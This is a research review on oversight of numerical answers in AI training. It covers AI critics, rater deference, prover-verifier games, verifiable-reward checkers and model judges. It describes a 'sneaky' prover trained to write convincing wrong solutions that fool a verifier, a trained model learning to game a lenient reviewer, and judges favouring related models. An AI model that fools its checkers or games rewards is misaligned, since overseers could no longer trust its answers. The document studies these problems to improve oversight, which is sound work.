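All three new layouts did significantly better than ordinary text on the first two measures, and the differences in time could be due to chance. (The paper prints the same overall test statistic, 13.12, for verdicts, steps and time, so at least two of the three are probably copying errors. The separate comparisons with ordinary text have their own figures.)

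Nine of every ten solutions were wrong, however, so a student who rejected all of them unread would have scored 90%, more than any group achieved. The percentages in the first column therefore depend mostly on the hit rate, *h*, and only slightly on the false alarm rate, *f*. The share of correct verdicts is 0.9*h* + 0.1(1 − *f*). Since *f* is between 0 and 1, the hit rate was between 71% and 82% for ordinary text and between 84% and 95% for the diagram. A layout that made students more suspicious of every solution would also have raised these scores.

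In practice a developer would have a model convert each answer into a diagram, as Zhou and colleagues did with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If the model corrected 620 to 720 in the diagram, the rater would approve an answer that the user never sees. A diagram of the heater calculation would also link power, hours, days and tariff without showing that the calculation leaves out a thermostat.

### The first AI critics

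In principle, an AI critic can expose any of the five heater errors. Two OpenAI studies tested critics with human raters, first on summaries and then on code, but neither measured how well the raters caught wrong numbers.

In 2022 Saunders and colleagues trained a model to criticise short summaries of one aspect of a longer passage. Raters wrote down as many flaws as they could find, taking as long as they needed. Some also saw eight criticisms from the model, which they could adopt with a click and then edit. With this help, raters found 45% of the flaws that writers had planted in misleading summaries, compared with 27% without it.

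The critic barely changed the share of raters' criticisms that were valid. The people who had written the misleading summaries judged 71% valid when raters had help and 73% when they did not. But raters with help wrote more criticisms. They produced 0.96 valid ones per summary instead of 0.62, which implies that invalid ones also rose, from about 0.2 to 0.4. Most of the additional criticisms were about omissions, and fewer were about inaccuracies.

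Saunders and colleagues also tested critics on sums of two six-digit numbers, where the critic had to name a wrong digit. A program judged the criticisms, so this part of the study doesn't show whether they would have helped a person.

In 2024, McAleese and colleagues trained a stronger critic, CriticGPT, to review code. Contractors inserted bugs into programs written by ChatGPT and rated several reviews of each altered program, and the researchers used these ratings to train the critic with RLHF. CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than contractors who reviewed the code unaided. For naturally occurring errors, contractors preferred its reviews to human ones 63% of the time.

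McAleese and colleagues attribute the contractors' poorer results first to the brevity of their reviews, then to gaps in their knowledge, and then to the difficulty of the bugs. The critic helped most obviously with the first problem. When contractors started from its comments, their reviews covered more of the serious problems. They also deleted many of its comments, so their reviews contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than the critic's own, but more than reviews people wrote alone.

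An AI critic that makes more comments catches more errors but also invents more. McAleese and colleagues could adjust this balance by favouring longer or shorter reviews, but did not know which setting would give the best training data. In a later post on its code reviewers, OpenAI describes the same trade-off and says earlier research such as CriticGPT wasn't suitable for practical deployment. Its newer model GPT-5.1-Codex, with access to the whole codebase, found more real bugs than GPT-5 and raised fewer false alarms.

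In 2024, researchers ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a rater had called "flawless", most of which contained no code. Where it reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer again with the criticism in view. In 24% of these cases, that person agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Second raters who re-examined "flawless" answers without a critic gave similarly poor ratings only 6% of the time.

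The difference probably overstates how much the critic improved raters' judgement. The 24% comes from answers the critic had singled out, while the 6% appears to come from "flawless" answers in general. These answers had no gold labels, so some raters may also have accepted wrong criticisms. Even so, the critic was clearly useful for choosing which answers to check again.

### Mistakes that newer critics make

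Models have improved so much since 2024 that CriticGPT's results are a poor guide to how many errors a critic built in late 2026 would catch. Critics can still accept flawed solutions and reject sound ones. *ProofCouncil* (2026) describes a system for open mathematical problems in which a critic helped keep out incorrect solutions on almost all of the problems. But on one problem, the critic accepted a proof that human referees rejected because it relied on a technical claim that the cited references did not prove. On another, it rejected at every stage a solution that the referees judged correct apart from minor revisions.

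A critic's judgement can also get worse as it follows a long piece of work. On a third problem, the critic that had seen the earlier discussion accepted seven versions of an incomplete proof, while a critic that had not seen it rejected all seven. A developer who wants to help raters should therefore probably give the critic only the question and the answer.

Critics can also approve steps that they do not understand. *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls this "rubber-stamping" and tackles it by showing the critic a correct solution while training it to criticise another solution. Human raters would no doubt benefit from a correct solution too, but a developer who has one can often tell whether an answer is right by comparing the final numbers.

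### Do raters defer to a wrong critic?

A critic can do harm even when it says nothing, because raters may take its silence as approval. Suppose a critic points out a share *c* of errors of some kind, and the rater accepts all of these warnings. If the rater catches each remaining error with probability *r*, their joint hit rate is

*c* + (1 − *c*)*r*.

Take an electrician who would catch 60% of thermostat errors alone, and a critic that catches 10%. If the electrician stays just as alert, the joint hit rate is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 64%. If the critic's silence makes the electrician less careful and *r* falls to 0.3, it is only 37%, well below what the electrician would have achieved alone. For arithmetic slips, with *c* at 0.9, the same loss of care would still leave a hit rate of 93%. A critic that is excellent at arithmetic could therefore earn trust that it doesn't deserve on modelling errors.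 (The percentages are invented to show the effect.)

The first study by Recchia and colleagues shows how much people defer to a chatbot when they cannot easily judge its answers. They gave 192 people four questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of the artificial language Lojban. Participants first guessed alone, then questioned GPT-3.5, which they knew was usually but not always right. Its direct answer was right on three of each person's four questions.

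Participants were right 55% of the time before using the chatbot and 71% afterwards. They would have scored 75% by always accepting its answer. On the 192 questions the chatbot got wrong, they gave the right answer 72 times (38%). The overall score implies that they also rejected about 18% of its correct answers.

Even the 38% overstates how well the participants judged the answers, because in 20 of the 72 cases the chatbot had switched to the right answer during the conversation. In another 40, the participants drew out contradictions or pieced together the answer from what the chatbot told them, which is the kind of checking a developer would want. The remaining 12 included misread answer scales, fruitless conversations and one person who already knew the answer.

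Still, participants moved only about half as far towards the chatbot's answer when it was wrong as when it was right, measured in log-odds (the logarithm of the odds they gave that answer). With the average shifts, someone who started undecided would end up 82% sure of a right answer and 69% sure of a wrong one.

In the study by Recchia and colleagues, half the participants read the chatbot's arguments for each of the two possible answers before questioning it. These participants were more accurate than the others when the chatbot's own answer was wrong, though this comparison was not planned in advance. Participants who read both arguments scored 73% overall, compared with 69% for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. For the heater question, a critic could make the best case for both 720 kWh and 620 kWh, and the rater could then compare the two multiplications.

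Other evidence is more favourable to critics. The raters who worked with CriticGPT deleted many of its comments, and those who worked with the earlier critic on summaries kept the share of valid criticisms almost constant. Bowman and colleagues found in 2022 that people who talked to a chatbot answered difficult questions better than people or the chatbot alone. But Recchia and colleagues reanalysed that experiment and found that longer conversations were associated with fewer correct answers on factual questions. They suggest that people succeeded partly by answering what they already knew and deferring to the chatbot on the rest.

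That would fit a review by Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) of 106 experiments on people working with AI, which Recchia and colleagues cite. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. Together they tended to outperform both when the people were better at the task than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. An electrician may therefore gain from an AI critic's help with the arithmetic, while a crowdworker with a critic may do worse than the critic alone.

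Raters who defer to the same critic also make more similar mistakes. If the critic misses a wrong number, a majority vote among three raters who relied on it does little to catch the error. McAleese and colleagues warn that critics could introduce new consistent biases into labels and so make RLHF less effective.

A good test of deference needs correct and incorrect advice in known proportions, and a record of what each rater thought beforehand. *EduPanel* (2026) has both, though its raters judged teaching videos instead of numbers. Twelve experts scored each video without help, then saw an AI's scores with a warning to verify them and not copy them. The researchers had changed 26 of the AI's scores by at least two points and checked that the errors were detectable from the video. Another 80 correct scores served as a comparison. *FindTheFlaws*, by Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, offers collections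 of solutions with annotated errors for testing critics and similar aids. A numerical version of the experiment could use similar material.

### Training a model to write checkable answers

All these aids leave the answer as the model wrote it. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) instead tried to train the model to write answers whose correctness is easier to judge, a quality they call legibility. A large model, the prover, wrote solutions to GSM8K-style problems, and a small model, the verifier, judged them. Both came from the GPT-4 family, but in the main experiment the verifier's initial training used about a thousandth as much computing power as the prover's.

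Training went in rounds, each with the same steps:

1. The researchers trained the verifier on solutions with known final answers, so that it gave correct solutions higher scores than wrong ones.
2. They told the prover to be either "helpful" or "sneaky". In the helpful role, it earned a reward for correct solutions that the verifier scored highly. In the sneaky role, it earned a reward for wrong solutions that the verifier scored highly.
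3. They added the prover's new solutions, including the wrong ones that had fooled the verifier, to the training material for the next round's verifier.

The reward for a solution depends on how the verifier scores it relative to others that the prover wrote for the same problem in the same role. Suppose four solutions score 3, 2, 0 and −1, with an average of 1. The first is 2 points above average, so in the helpful role it earns +2 if it is correct and −2 if it is wrong. In the sneaky role, the signs are reversed. The two below-average solutions each earn −1, whether they are correct or not. The prover can therefore do well only by writing solutions that the verifier scores highly, and each round it becomes harder to get a high score with a wrong solution.

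Kirchner and colleagues hoped that if only correct answers could convince a small model, people would find those answers clear too. The method worked only within a range of verifier sizes. Training became unstable when the verifier was ten times smaller still, and a verifier as large as the prover did not become harder to fool. The researchers say that poor training settings may be partly to blame for both failures.

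### The 45-second test

Kirchner and colleagues tested whether people found the solutions easier to judge by collecting 15,983 judgements from 75 contractors, after excluding four who did no better than chance. The contractors had 45 seconds to decide whether a solution was valid, without a calculator, scratch paper or the internet, and had to guess if time ran out. They saw similar numbers of correct and incorrect solutions from each stage of training and did not learn whether their verdicts were right.

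For comparison, the researchers also trained a prover for correctness alone. Its solutions grew longer because it solved each problem in several ways, and they eventually became almost unintelligible, even when the final answer was right.

| Source of the solutions | How well contractors judged them |
|---|---|
| Prover before either kind of training | They reliably told correct solutions from incorrect ones |
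| Prover trained for correctness alone | They made nearly twice as many errors and took longer |
| Helpful prover after the game | They did about as well as before training |

The paper plots the contractors' accuracy but doesn't state the percentages. The figure of nearly twice as many errors comes from OpenAI's summary of the work, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024). The game let the prover become more accurate without the loss of legibility that training for correctness alone had caused, but it did not make solutions easier to judge than they had been at the start.

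The sneaky solutions show what kind of wrong number survives such training. In one, Tom and Jerry split the cost of painting 1,150 square feet, and a $50 gallon of paint covers 400. The solution gives 1,150 divided by 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875, so it rounds up to four gallons and charges them $100 each. They need three gallons and should pay $75 each. A calculator would quickly reveal the error, but the contractors were not allowed to use one.

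In another OpenAI example, a calculator would catch the sneaky prover's mistake in the first round but not in the third. Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. In the first round, the prover wrote that 5 × 9 is 36. By the third, it wrote that Shawna is 3 × 5 = 15 and her father is 5 × 15 = 75. Both multiplications are correct, but the first uses the father's multiplier for Shawna, so a rater will find the mistake only by returning to the problem.

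Kirchner and colleagues' abstract also states that people became worse at judging sneaky solutions as the game went on. This result is much weaker because it comes from an earlier pilot with ten contractors and a one-minute limit. The contractors saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or tiredness may have affected their accuracy. The researchers warn about this in the paper and call the pilot "potentially flawed", but the abstract doesn't mention it.

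### The price of legibility

The game's prover was easier to judge than the one trained for correctness alone, but it solved fewer problems. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a legibility tax. OpenAI reports that the game produced half the improvement that training for correctness alone did. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put accuracy at about 60% for the game's prover and about 80% for the other.

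A loss of accuracy this large can cancel the benefit of legibility to someone who relies on the answers. In 100 problems, the more accurate prover gets 20 wrong and the more legible one 40. If people miss half of the first model's wrong solutions and a quarter of the second's, they miss 10 from each. The contractors' results suggest that the miss rate fell by about half, assuming that misses fell in proportion to all their errors. A developer who wants accurate labels would still gain from legibility, because the raters' verdicts would be right more often.

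Kim and Lee used two models to try to avoid the loss of accuracy that comes from training a model to write checkable solutions. They trained a solver only to get the right answer, then trained a translator to rewrite the solver's solution so that a small verifier could check it, while keeping the same final answer. In a sneaky role, the translator wrote arguments for wrong answers, as in the original game.

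| Model | Problems solved correctly |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Prover trained with a version of the original game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time on the test problems, so the tax almost disappeared. But Kim and Lee used small, old models (the translator was the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2). They also suggest that the original game may have done badly partly because their prover had no chance to reason before writing its solution.

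They also did not test the translations on people. They observed that the solutions became shorter and more structured, which is encouraging, but a tidy layout is also one of the cues that lead raters to accept wrong answers. The solver was wrong on 43% of the problems, and on those the translator's job was to keep the wrong answer. In the theoretical version of the game, the translator gets a higher reward for making that answer convincing, though the reward in the experiments was meant to discourage this. A rater might well find a wrong figure of 620 kWh easier to reject in a muddled solution than in a well-presented one.

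### Whether raters lacked time or ability

Kirchner and colleagues' contractors were probably limited mainly by time. They could judge school mathematics when the solutions were clear, but they did worse when the solutions were long and confusing, and they were told in the instructions that they might not have time to read everything. The experiment therefore shows that legibility matters to hurried raters without a calculator, but doesn't show how much it would matter to someone with ten minutes and a spreadsheet.

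People don't always use extra time when they have it. The students in Zhou and colleagues' study had no time limit on similar problems, but they spent only about a minute on each and misjudged more than a quarter of the solutions shown in ordinary text. They did better with a clearer layout, in no more time, which suggests that they had trouble following the working but probably knew enough mathematics.

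Lack of knowledge also limited raters on harder material. The human reviewers compared with CriticGPT spent far longer on each program and still missed many bugs, partly because they lacked some of the knowledge they needed. Few of Recchia and colleagues' participants could have judged a sentence in Lojban without first learning the language. They spent about seven minutes on each question, and a possible £6 bonus for good questioning did not make them more accurate.

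## Which numbers can be checked without a human rater

Raters lack the time or the knowledge to check every number, so developers would benefit from leaving some of the checking to software. A claim is checkable by software if a procedure can decide it from stated inputs. For example, software can check "3 × 8 × 30 = 720" because the claim contains everything the procedure needs. To check "The heater uses 720 kWh", it would also need the duty cycle, which is the share of the 8 hours during which the heater draws power, and neither the prompt nor the answer gives it.

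*Catch It Where It Happens* (2026) describes a checker for mathematics that passes each claim to an algebra program while the model is still writing. Each check has four possible outcomes: the claim holds, the claim fails, the program can't evaluate it, or time runs out. The checker interrupts the model only when a claim fails. A checker for the heater answer also needs to be able to give no verdict, or it will have to return one on the thermostat without enough information.

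| Error | Can a program settle it? | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic slip: 620 kWh | Yes | The figures in the prompt |
| Unit slip: 720 kW | Yes | Software that carries units through the calculation |
| Scale slip: $1.08 | Yes | The $0.15 tariff in the prompt, not the one in the answer's working |
| Source error: $108 instead of $180 | Not from the prompt and answer alone | A price list, to check the $0.15 itself |
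| Modelling error: $108 instead of $54 | Not from the prompt and answer alone | The heater's duty cycle |

The tariff in the prompt is $0.15, so a program can check whether the answer used it. To check whether $0.15 is the true tariff, the program needs a price list, and someone has to choose the right supplier, plan and date. The duty cycle depends on the room, the weather and the thermostat setting, so the user would have to supply it or the answer would have to include a value labeled as an assumption.

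*Think Again or Think Longer?* (2026) sorts checks similarly. A program can redo the arithmetic for many problems, but it can only partly check units and scale, or whether the answer used every condition in the question. *Neuro-symbolic PRM* (2026) describes a program that recomputes each step and compares the units, but notes that passing these checks "does not strictly guarantee scientific correctness".

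### Rewards from known answers

Developers already train models on checkable claims without preference pairs. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program extracts the final answer, compares it with a known one, and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. If the known answer is $108, an answer of $93 gets a reward of 0, however well the model presents it.

Someone still has to supply the known answer, and it may be wrong. If that person forgot to account for the thermostat, the program will penalise the correct answer of $54. Some benchmarks have many wrong answers in their keys. The program also doesn't check the working, so an answer that says "720 kW" instead of "720 kWh" and then gives "$108" earns the full reward.

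Right answers often come from faulty reasoning. For *Right Is Not Enough* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), mathematics graduate students read solutions to 146 competition problems from DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two models trained with rewards for correct final answers. The final answer was right in 80.1% of the solutions, but the reasoning was sound in only 39.7%. On problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the models got 13 of 31 answers right, none of them by sound reasoning. The standard was strict, since a correct guess from a pattern counted as unsound. Both models are also old now.

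A tolerance for rounding lets further mistakes through. Nusrat (2026), in *MedPhysBench*, tested this on calculations that hospital physicists do for radiation treatment and medical imaging. A program deliberately made each typical mistake 500 times, and a grader compared the final numbers with the correct ones. The grader rejected 71% to 100% of the results when a mistake typically changed the number by at least twice the tolerance, but at most 48% when it typically changed the number by less than the tolerance. In the hardest beam calibrations, the grader accepted every result that left out either of two required corrections. In the same kind of calculation, GPT-6 Luna, one of the models Nusrat tested, also made two errors that cancelled each other out.

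### Correct answers that checkers reject

Checkers that follow fixed rules seldom accept a wrong final answer, but they reject many correct ones. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested three common checkers on mathematics problems. Over 99% of the answers the checkers accepted were correct, but the checkers accepted only 86% of correct answers on average, and fewer than 60% on general science questions. For example, a checker may not recognise "180 minutes" as "3 hours". *TinyV* (2025) identifies ordinary words in the answer or the answer key as the main cause of these rejections.

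Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, rewrote 4,990 known answers without changing their meaning. Four checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewritten answers. In one widely used set-up, spaces and punctuation caused 93% of the failures, so adding a full stop to a correct fraction could change the reward from 1 to 0.

One checker also accepted some wrong answers because it allowed an error of one part in 10,000. It caught every answer that was off by one when the correct number was below 10,000, but none when it was 10,000 or more. That tolerance is harmless for an electricity bill but not for an exact count.

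Checkers also follow different rules on units. When Xin added a unit to a correct number, two checkers accepted every such answer and another accepted half. A checker that discards units would also accept them all, but it would then accept 720 kW when the correct answer is 720 kWh. *CoSineVerifier* (2025) gives its checker a unit-conversion tool but tells it to accept a correct number with no unit. *AutoVerifier* (2026) accepts a missing unit only when the question specifies it, and abstains when given a unit it doesn't support. The reward in *Physics-R1* (2026) includes a bonus for any unit the software recognises, even if it is the wrong one.

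A language model can compare answers more flexibly than fixed rules can. Huang and colleagues had a small model review only the answers that the rules had rejected, and the average score of the model they were training rose from 55.0% to 57.3%. But when they trained the reviewing model to recognise more correct answers, the other model learned to produce wrong answers that the reviewer accepted. Gupta and Joshi report that on one set of mathematics problems, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones.

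### Model judges with tools

Many questions have no known answer to compare with, so a developer without human raters needs a model to judge the answers. Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025), in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested whether tools improve such a judge. For each pair of answers, a model first selects whichever of three tools seem useful: web search, code execution or a mathematics checker, which also runs code. The search tool splits an answer into separate facts and looks each one up. The model then uses the results to pick the better answer. If it selects no tools, an ordinary model judge decides.

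For the factual test, GPT-4o mini wrote two answers to each of 100 questions, and the researchers inserted one to three errors into one answer of each pair. They describe the errors as "wrong numbers, names, or dates" and don't report the three kinds separately, so the test is only partly about numbers. In a pair about the Leaning Tower of Pisa, one answer gives the tower's height as nine storeys and the other as eight.

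The table shows how often two judges based on GPT-4o agreed with the gold label. RewardMATH is a set of 483 mathematics problems, each with a correct and an incorrect solution.

| Test | Simple judge | Simple judge with tools | Stronger judge | Stronger judge with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeded factual errors | 63% | 81% | 78% | 80% |
| RewardMATH | 75.4% | 92.8% | 87.9% | 92.6% |

The simple judge's instructions are only to select the better text. The stronger judge has longer instructions and writes its own answer before comparing the other two. On factual errors, the longer instructions alone raised agreement from 63% to 78%, and tools then added only 2 points.

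Three non-experts judged the same factual pairs. They called 18% of the pairs ties and agreed with the gold label on 76.8% of the rest. If each tie counts as half right, their score is about 72%.

Tools helped most with difficult programming problems, where they raised the stronger judge's agreement from 38% to 72%. On 116 school mathematics problems from GSM8K that GPT-4o had failed to solve, the judges with tools chose the correct solution only about 56% of the time, and the stronger judge did better without tools. GPT-4o may have misread these problems and then written code based on the same misreading, but the researchers didn't test this explanation.

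Findeis and colleagues gave GPT-4o search and code execution without the steps for choosing a tool and weighing the results, and found no notable gain on any of the four datasets they tried. On easy programming tasks, tools lowered agreement by up to 9 points. GPT-4o is an old model, so these results are better evidence of where tools can fail than of how accurate a judge would be now.

### Correctness before style

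A judge that finds an error must still decide how much it matters. Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) argue in *JudgeBench* that judges should consider first whether an answer follows the instructions, then whether it is correct, and only then its style. If someone asks for the capital of Spain, "1+1=2" is true but should rank below "Barcelona", which is wrong but at least attempts the question. Likewise, two plain lines with the correct figure of 720 kWh should rank above a polished page that gives 620 kWh. They argue that crowdworkers often reverse this order on hard questions.

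This rule is sensible when a question has one final number, but it is harder to apply to long answers that each contain a mistake, because the judge must still decide which mistake is worse.

Tan and colleagues built 350 pairs from GPT-4o's answers to hard questions, each with one correct and one incorrect answer. The AI judges saw every pair twice, once in each order, and got no credit for inconsistent verdicts. GPT-4o scored 50.9% with simple instructions and 56.6% with the longer ones that Findeis and colleagues also used. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 80.9%. A judge that guessed at random each time would get both verdicts right on only 25% of the pairs, though Tan and colleagues treat 50% as the score for guessing.

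Wizwand's leaderboard *LLM-as-a-Judge on JudgeBench* lists scores from January 2026 of 60.4% to 84.2%, all for open models well behind the strongest of late 2026. A high score also may not carry over to other tests. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) ran 21 judges on JudgeBench and two other benchmarks, and some judges moved by as many as 14 places in the ranking between benchmarks.

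### How well current models check calculations

In a test by Nusrat in October 2026, twelve models without tools checked a colleague's medical physics calculations, half of which contained a planted error. They were given all the inputs, plus either the full worksheet or only the final result. Five models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, caught at least 96.7% of the errors and wrongly rejected at most 4% of the correct calculations. Weaker models raised far more false alarms, and Mistral Large 3 rejected 85% of the correct final results.

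These hit rates may overstate how often subtle mistakes are caught, because 85% of the planted errors changed the result by 5% or more. Nusrat also planted no errors in the inputs, so the test doesn't cover mistakes such as an outdated tariff.

One of the planted errors does resemble the forgotten thermostat. It omits a correction for distance from the radiation source, and every other line follows correctly from the formulas shown. In a follow-up with 20 versions of this error, three of the strongest models found the omission in every worksheet, while three weaker ones accepted 16 to 18 of the 20. One of the weaker models, GPT-6 Luna, had applied the correction in 17 of its own 20 calculations. Even Claude Opus 5.5, which always applied it in its own calculations, accepted 6 of the 20 wrong answers when given only the final result. Strong models can detect a missing step, at least when given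 the working. But these problems gave the geometry that makes the correction necessary, whereas the heater question doesn't mention a thermostat.

*Symbolic Augmentation Closes a Canonical-Equivalence Blind Spot in Neural Fact-Checkers* (Zhang, 2026) gives separate figures for units. Checkers compared 1,500 summary sentences with their scientific sources and sorted any errors by type. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the hit rate with the share of flags that are correct. A perfect score is 1. A scale error here is a number at least ten times too large or too small.

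| Checker | Unit errors | Scale errors |
|---|---|---|
| Program with a table of units | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

The program probably did badly because it had to find the right quantities in ordinary sentences before it could convert them, though it makes no errors in the conversion itself. Language models wrote and labelled the test sentences, so the test may have favoured other language models, but a human check of 50 labels found 94% of them correct.

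### The dispute over removing people

The case for removing human raters is strongest for calculations with stated inputs, because the best models now catch nearly every large error in these and are cheap to run. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) puts the cost of grading a proof with gpt-oss-120B, an open model, at $0.0016. Three minutes of a $14-an-hour contractor's time costs over 400 times as much. Findeis and colleagues' best judges also beat the non-experts, which suggests that hurried raters aren't a high standard.

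Even so, Findeis and colleagues want model judges to complement people, not replace them, because a model trained on a judge's verdicts may learn to give answers that judge rates highly. Model judges can also favour answers from related models. *Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) found that OpenAI's o4-mini gave 41.3% more points to solutions from OpenAI models, relative to human experts' marks.

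In the same study, o3-mini and Claude 3.7 overrated flawed proofs from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, although they had a marking scheme and a correct solution. The experts gave o3-mini's own proofs an average of 0.9 points out of 42, while o3-mini gave them 19.5 and Claude 3.7 gave 17.1. Newer graders seem better. In the 2026 study of proof grading, Claude Opus 4.7 matched the human pass-or-fail verdict on 85.5% of 200 proofs.

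The two sides are partly talking about different judgements. A tired rater adds little when a program has already multiplied 3 by 8 by 30. But no final number settles whether a proof is right, and the heater's cost depends on facts that nobody has stated. Without a rater in such cases, the model both chooses the assumptions and judges whether they are acceptable.

### Sending only some answers to people

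A developer can also have a model check every answer and have people review only the ones it flags. Suppose 10 of 1,000 calculations are wrong, and the model catches 99% of errors and rejects 4% of correct results, as Claude Opus 5.5 did when it saw only the results. It would flag about 50 answers, roughly 10 of them wrong. Raters who would have had three minutes for each of the 1,000 answers could spend an hour on each flagged one. With gpt-oss-20b, which caught 96% of errors but rejected 39% of correct results, they would have nearly 400 answers to review and less than eight minutes for each.

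OpenAI's trial of CriticGPT on "flawless" answers supports this approach. But errors that the model misses never reach a person, so the developer should also have people check a random sample of the accepted answers.

Another option is to have people check the answers on which model judges are unreliable. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) reports that judges were correct on about 95% to 97% of items overall, but on only 60% to 65% of those classed as ambiguous. For one model, GLM-5.3, ambiguous items accounted for 106 of 121 errors. People could concentrate on such items if the developer could recognise them in advance.

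Some doubtful items need a different automatic check before they go to a person. *Reasoning Is Not Free* (2026) finds that letting a judge reason at length helps mostly with mathematics and code, and little with factual knowledge. For facts, *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) reports that giving judges retrieved documents raised their accuracy on every set of questions, in one case from 44% to 88%. A judge could therefore recompute the 720 kWh and look up the tariff, leaving a person to decide which tariff applies.

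Disagreement between models could also help identify answers that need human review. In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026), three models judge each case independently, and a stronger model settles any disagreement. A developer could send those disagreements to people instead. But if all three models leave out the thermostat, they will agree on $108 and nobody will review the answer.
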